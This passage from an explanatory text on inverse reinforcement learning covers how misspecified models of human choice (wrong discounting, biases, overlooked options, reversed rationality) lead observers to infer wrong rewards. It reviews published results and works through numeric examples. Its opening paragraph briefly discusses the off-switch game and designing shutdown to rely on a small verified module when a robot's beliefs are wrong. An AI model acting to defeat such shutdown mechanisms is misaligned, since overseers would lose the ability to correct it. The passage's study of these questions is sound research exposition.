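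The theorem in the off-switch game holds if the robot's probabilities are correct, but Carey objects that a shutdown button is there for the cases in which such assumptions fail. A wider prior helps, as irrelevant features did in the simulations by Milli and colleagues, but no program can reason about every possible reward and world. Carey therefore argues for designs whose shutdown depends on something easier to check than a whole prior, such as one small, verified module. This is a reason not to rely on a posterior for safety, but it does not favour the point estimate, which is the narrowest possible prior.

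## When the demonstrator does not choose as assumed

A posterior covers only the errors that its model allows for. The posteriors in the ditch example all assume that the walker knows the risk of falling. Suppose instead that the true $w$ is 7.79 and the walker optimistically thinks the shortcut leads to the ditch one time in four, when the true risk is one half. The safe path then seems better to the walker by $(1+w)/4$, or 2.2, so the walker takes it nine times in ten. An observer who assumes that the walker knows the true risk sees the same record as before and estimates $w$ as 3.39.

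| Trips observed | Best estimate of $w$ | 90% interval, $w$ flat from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.39 | 1.0 to 9.3 |
| 100 | 3.39 | 2.4 to 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.39 | 3.3 to 3.5 |

After ten trips the interval is wide enough to include the true value, 7.79. After 100 it excludes that value, and every further trip makes the observer more confident of the wrong number. The cause is misspecification, a mismatch between how the demonstrator chooses and how the model assumes they choose. More data do not correct this, because they only bring the estimate closer to the reward that fits best under the model.

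Here the fit is perfect, so no test at the fork could reveal the mistake. The mistake does no harm if a machine only has to reproduce the walker's choices. But in the earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and a bet that ends in the ditch one time in five, the machine takes the bet because it calculates the bet's value as 1.12, when the true value to the walker is 0.24.

### What each model tolerates

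Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches are harmless. They treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer assumes a function $f$, while the demonstrator, whose true reward is $R^*$, follows another function $g$. With unlimited data, the observer finds a reward $R_h$ for which

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

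The assumed model $f$ is robust to the real model $g$ if three conditions hold. The model $f$ must be able to explain every policy that $g$ can produce, the inferred reward $R_h$ must be equivalent to the true reward $R^*$ whatever $R^*$ is, and the observer must also find an equivalent reward when $f$ is correct. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The strict standard requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order, and the weaker one requires only that they have the same optimal policies.

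| Assumed model | Mismatches that preserve the ranking of policies | Mismatches that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Softmax over the optimal Q | A wrong beta | Any model in which every action is possible and the best actions are the most probable |
| Softmax over the soft Q | A wrong beta | Some, but with no simple description |

A wrong beta is harmless in this sense because it only rescales the reward. This requires that no reward is fixed in advance, whereas in the shortcut example the goal's reward was fixed. The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

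The optimal-Q model tolerates more departures from the assumed choice rule under the weaker standard because it always treats the most frequent action as the best one. Suppose a demonstrator usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. The observer will misjudge how much worse the other actions are, but will still identify the best action in every state.

The soft-Q model, which MCE IRL uses, lacks this protection. In the two-door example, if each of the room's ten exits is worth 2 and the corridor's single exit is worth 1, an optimal-Q demonstrator with a beta of 1 enters the room 73 per cent of the time. A soft-Q observer would expect 91 per cent even if all the exits were equally good, so it concludes that the room's exits are worse than the corridor's by 1.3 and picks the wrong door. The opposite mismatch is just as harmful. If the room's exits are worse by 1, a soft-Q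 demonstrator still enters the room 79 per cent of the time, and an optimal-Q observer concludes that they are better by 1.3.

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in trivial environments or for restricted sets of rewards. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that a discount factor and transition probabilities close to the true ones would give a reward close to the true one, but left the question for later work.

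### How small mismatches become large errors

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct model of how the demonstrator chooses can still give a badly wrong reward. They standardise two rewards before measuring the distance between them, so that potential shaping and scale make no difference. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite order, and 0.5 means that the rewards are roughly unrelated. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other.

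The result for discounting applies to any two different discount factors, however close. For some true rewards, the reward the observer infers can be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one. For example, suppose a person can invest now, at a cost to them of 94.5, to receive a reward of 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, investing is worth 0.5 to them, so at a beta of 1 they invest 62 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the reward is 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.96 infers a cost of 95.5 from this behaviour. If a machine then plans with the inferred cost and the person's real discount factor, it values investing at −0.5 and does not invest.

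The error in the cost is 100 times the error in the discount factor, and it grows without limit as the sums grow. But the example depends on large rewards that almost cancel. If the delayed reward were 1, the same mistake about discounting would shift the inferred cost by only 0.01.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the effect of assuming wrong transition probabilities with a grid whose floor is slippery, so that each move goes straight ahead or to either forward diagonal with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for any move that goes right, straight or diagonally, and −1 for any move that goes left. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, so they produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight ahead, trying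 to go right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. An observer who wrongly assumes a dry floor will therefore infer that moving straight right is good, even if the demonstrator has the second reward.

The demonstrator's choices may also differ from those the model predicts. For any continuous behavioural model, including both softmax models, two rewards can produce almost identical policies yet rank policies in nearly opposite orders. For example, a walker who takes the safe path 50.1 per cent of the time slightly prefers it, while one who takes it 49.9 per cent of the time slightly prefers the shortcut. Excluding very small rewards does not solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which does not affect choices.

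These theorems concern the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail. For a walker who takes the safe path 90 per cent of the time, changing that figure by 0.1 percentage points moves the estimate of $w$ by only 0.02. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a model might fail their test and still do well for most rewards. They suggest studying only likely rewards, and restricting the rewards that the observer considers, as long as the true one is still included. They leave open whether similar results hold for people who discount hyperbolically, that is, who are much more impatient about the near future than about the distant one.

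Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan had earlier reached a more hopeful result, that the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Their result requires the likelihood to curve sharply enough around a unique best reward. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best reward, and that nobody has shown when the curvature condition holds. The theory therefore establishes that an accurate human model can still produce an inaccurate reward, but not how often this happens.

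### Biases that reveal more

Simulations give some idea of the typical error in the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, altered value iteration to simulate eight kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One made random errors. Others overestimated their control over events, expected good or bad luck, weighed losses differently from gains, or cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience. The last three were short-sighted in different ways. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they could not have checked the inferences against it.

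The random-error demonstrator chooses by a softmax but values later choices at the average value of the actions it will actually pick, so it uses neither the optimal Q nor the soft Q.

One study computed the exact posterior for an observer who knew the demonstrator's bias, in 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate rewards. Given enough data, seven of the eight biases led, at some strength, to better inference than perfect planning, although the researchers had expected perfect planners to be the most informative. The exception was the distorted weighing of gains and losses, which never helped.

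In a grid with a hole and two rewards, a perfect planner always walks around the hole to the larger reward, whether the smaller, nearer one is worth 1 or nothing. A planner who looks only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth something. An observer can therefore learn whether the smaller reward exists only from the short-sighted planner's route.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, with four candidate rewards that differed in how much the driver valued speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two cars, so the observer learned almost nothing. The log-loss of its posterior was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for giving the four rewards equal probability. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. This difference in behavior halved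 the log-loss to 0.690.

The optimistic walker is also more informative than a realistic one. With $w$ at 7.79, a realist would take the shortcut once in 82 trips, while the optimist takes it once in ten. If the observer knows exactly how optimistic the walker is, each of the optimist's trips gives about 1.9 times as much information about $w$ as one of the realist's.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume random errors with a beta of 10, regardless of the demonstrator's real bias, inference became much worse. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior. In the grid, for example, a short-sighted planner heads for a poor reward because the rich one is beyond its horizon. An observer who assumes only random errors concludes that the poor reward is nearly as good as the rich one.

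An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Observers who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than those who assumed random errors. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. But each simulated demonstrator had a single bias from a known list, whereas real people have several biases at once, some of which psychologists have probably not described.

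### Options the demonstrator never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. In Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice, though a cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes they compared both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

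The walker can mislead an observer in the same way. Suppose the walker overlooks the shortcut on four trips out of five, and on the fifth is equally likely to take either path because the ditch is as pleasant as the goal. This walker takes the safe path nine times in ten, so the observer estimates $w$ as 3.39, although its true value is −1. If the walker never notices the shortcut, the record contains only safe choices and the estimate grows without limit.

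Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on grids with lava, where a simulated person chose the best route from one set and a robot interpreted the choice using another. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the person's actual set. When the robot's set included all the person's routes plus a better one, the average loss was 0.23. When it included a better route but lacked some of the person's routes, the average loss was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7.

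The largest losses occurred when the person's choice was the worst route in the robot's set. For example, a person with only bad options might pick the one that crosses slightly less lava. If every other route in the robot's set is shorter and crosses even less lava, the robot infers that the person prefers long routes through lava, when the person actually prefers the opposite.

Some mistakes about options cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from their actual options as from the options the robot assumes, and the case with the two sets swapped is equally likely. The expected loss is then zero, because the harm in one case equals the benefit in the other. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options instead of too few, which makes the worst inferences less likely. This wouldn't help with the peanuts, where the robot mistakenly assumes an option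 that the shopper never noticed.

### Reward or irrationality?

Several different walkers could have produced the same record. The table adds a perverse one, who follows the softmax in reverse and so takes the worse path more often. The last column gives each walker's chance of choosing "safe" if there were a bridge over the ditch that every walker could see.

| How the walker chooses | True $w$ | "Safe" at the old risk | "Safe" with a bridge |
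|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, knowing the risk | 3.39 | 90% | 50% |
| Softmax, believing the risk is one in four | 7.79 | 90% | 50% |
| Overlooks the shortcut on four trips in five | −1 | 90% | 90% |
| Reversed softmax | −5.39 | 90% | 50% |

The bridge lets us identify the inattentive walker, and a shortcut where a fall is certain could distinguish the optimist from the realist. But no environment can reveal the perverse walker, because someone who loves the ditch and always tends to choose badly will behave exactly like someone who hates it and tends to choose well.

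Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into a policy. Behaviour shows only the policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same one. Three of these pairs are available for any demonstrator:

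- a perfect planner, with a reward for doing whatever the demonstrator does
- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero
- the true planner and the true reward, both reversed.

A reviewer's summary of the paper for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) highlighted the reversed pair because it explains the behaviour with the opposite of the true reward.

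When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Here that would mean preferring the planner and reward pair with the shortest description, for instance as a computer program. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this does not single out the true pair. With a few extra lines, the shortest program for any pair that produces the observed policy can compute that policy and then define a reward for following it or a planner that always outputs it. Adding two minus signs to the program reverses the original pair. These bad explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one, however complicated the behaviour is. The true pair may be longer than any of them, because it has to describe human values and human biases separately.

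One could reply that a prior favouring short programs would give the reversed pair slightly less weight than the original, because its two minus signs make it longer. But this advantage depends on the programming language, and it doesn't help the true pair if a false pair is even shorter.

Another reply is that scientists ignore the same ambiguity. No observation can change the relative probability of two physical theories that always make the same predictions, and nobody needs to choose between them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, accepts this for physics. With preferences, the choice matters even if the predictions never differ. A machine that acts for the walker would keep them out of the ditch under one explanation and push them into it under the other.

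The most practical reply is that weak assumptions remove the worst explanations. Nobody seriously believes that people systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong agree that the solution is to make such assumptions, which they call normative assumptions and say "cannot be deduced exclusively from observations". Assuming that people usually choose well rules out the perverse walker, but it does not distinguish the optimist from the realist at the fork. An observer that wants to learn more about a person's reward has to assume more about their mistakes.

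### Learning the bias from data

With suitable assumptions, a program can try to learn the demonstrator's planner instead of an analyst specifying it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated demonstrator plans across many tasks, and inferred the rewards together with the planner.

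Their method assumes that the demonstrator has the same bias in every task. To separate the planner from the reward, it also needs either some tasks whose rewards are known or a demonstrator who plans nearly optimally. With known rewards, for example, the program can first learn how the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward, then apply this to new tasks. Chan and colleagues report that the method improved very little on assuming Boltzmann choice. Shah and colleagues attributed this to the network, which was a less reliable planner than an exact algorithm. The result is therefore better evidence about the tools of 2019 than about whether biases can be learned.

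In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan replace the assumption that errors at different moments are independent. They assume that a person has a whole policy, with good policies exponentially more probable than bad ones:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return. The person then follows this policy throughout, so a mistake made once is likely to recur. As an observer watches, Bayesian inference narrows down which policy the person has.

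The walker with a sore knee takes the shortcut ten times in a row although $w$ is 3.39. The usual softmax still gives the safe path a 90 per cent chance on the next trip, because it treats the ten choices as independent errors. If a policy is a fixed chance of taking the safe path, and all chances are equally plausible before the exponential weighting, Laidlaw and Dragan's model gives the safe path a 67 per cent chance before the first trip and a 10 per cent chance after the ten shortcuts.

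Laidlaw and Dragan tested how well the model predicts and cooperates with people in a cooking game. It did about as well as models trained to imitate people and used far less data. The reward in that game is known, so the test does not show how well the model would recover an unknown one. The model also assumes that the person's policy stays fixed.

A third approach keeps the softmax but lets beta vary from one judgement to another. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply it to people who compare two responses from a language model, a common source of training data for such models. Another language model estimates the probability $D$ that a given judgement reflects a cognitive bias, and the program sets

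$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k(\theta - D)\big)},$$

where $k$ and $\theta$ are constants that the analyst tunes. Judgements that look biased get a beta near 0 and have little influence on the learned reward. In tests where three quarters of the labels favoured the biased response, models trained this way chose the unbiased response more often than models trained with a fixed beta.

Lowering beta can make a program disregard a biased judgement, but it gives no information about what the person would have preferred without the bias. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise bias. Horter and colleagues tuned it on questions with known correct answers, which are rarely available when people express what they want.

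### Demonstrators who are still learning

People also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences. The answer depends on what the observer assumes about how the person learns.

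The weaker assumption is "no regret", which means that the learner's average loss per step relative to the best policy shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then predict the best action almost as well as the learner finds it, by assuming that the learner's latest action in each state is the best one there. In general, the observer can't learn more than this. If a learner always picks the same film, they might dislike all the others or enjoy them just as much, and the observer could not tell which from any amount of data.

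The stronger assumption is that the learner chooses by a softmax over estimates that converge to the true values. These values are the rewards when a single choice is repeated, and the optimal Q-values when there are several states. The observer calculates how often the learner has taken each action and finds the values for which a softmax gives those frequencies. If the learner's total error over $T$ steps grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error also falls towards zero.

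Suppose the walker doesn't know about the ditch for the first ten trips and takes each path half the time, then learns about it and takes the safe path nine times in ten. If the choices match these rates, the observer's estimate of $w$ is 0.7 after ten further trips, 2.7 after 100 and 3.3 after 1,000. The early choices distort the estimate for a long time, but their effect eventually disappears.

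These guarantees require the observer to fix the sum or average of the rewards or Q-values in advance, because behaviour reveals only the differences between them. The observer also has to know beta, and the bound on the error is larger when some actions are very rare. It is still a conjecture that an observer can always efficiently match a softmax learner's whole pattern of choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that their model requires people to learn the true values perfectly, which they may never do. A walker who always remains optimistic would still mislead the observer.

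### Demonstrators of differing skill

Some records come from several people, none of whom performs the whole task well. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a model of how these people choose. They assume only that the analyst can state, for each demonstrator $k$, a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person's expected return falls below the best possible. A reward remains in consideration if every demonstrator stays within their limit:

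$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return under the reward $r$. Every new demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set. The true reward stays in it as long as the limits are correct, so demonstrators with different gaps in their knowledge can together rule out most of the wrong rewards.

In a grid with 20 hidden portals that shorten the journey, each simulated demonstrator knew only one portal and otherwise took the ordinary route. Kim and colleagues measured the gap, under the learned reward, between the best possible return and the return of the truly best policy, so lower scores are better and 0 is ideal. Their method scored 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20, while a maximum entropy method scored 0.564 and 0.550. The maximum entropy method hardly improved because it assigns high reward to what demonstrators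 do often, and most of them walked past most of the portals.

They found a similar pattern with a small language model that learned to judge arithmetic solutions from five demonstrators, each competent with one of five tools. The learned scores were higher for the best solution than for one with at most one error in 70 per cent of cases on average, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum entropy method. Scoring all solutions equally would have reached 50 per cent. In both tests the demonstrators' mistakes were systematic, the kind that a softmax model handles worst.

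The method leaves a set of rewards, which can include useless ones such as a constant reward. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a baseline policy, known to be much worse, by the widest margin. This again gives a point estimate that depends on a convention.

The limits are also assumptions about people. If an analyst assumes that the walker loses at most 0.3 per trip, a record of nine safe choices in ten restricts $w$ to between −1.7 and 5.0. This range includes the true value for the realist and the inattentive walker. But the optimist with a $w$ of 7.79 loses 0.44 per trip, so the limit would exclude the true value. When the real limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually. They leave a more principled method to future work.
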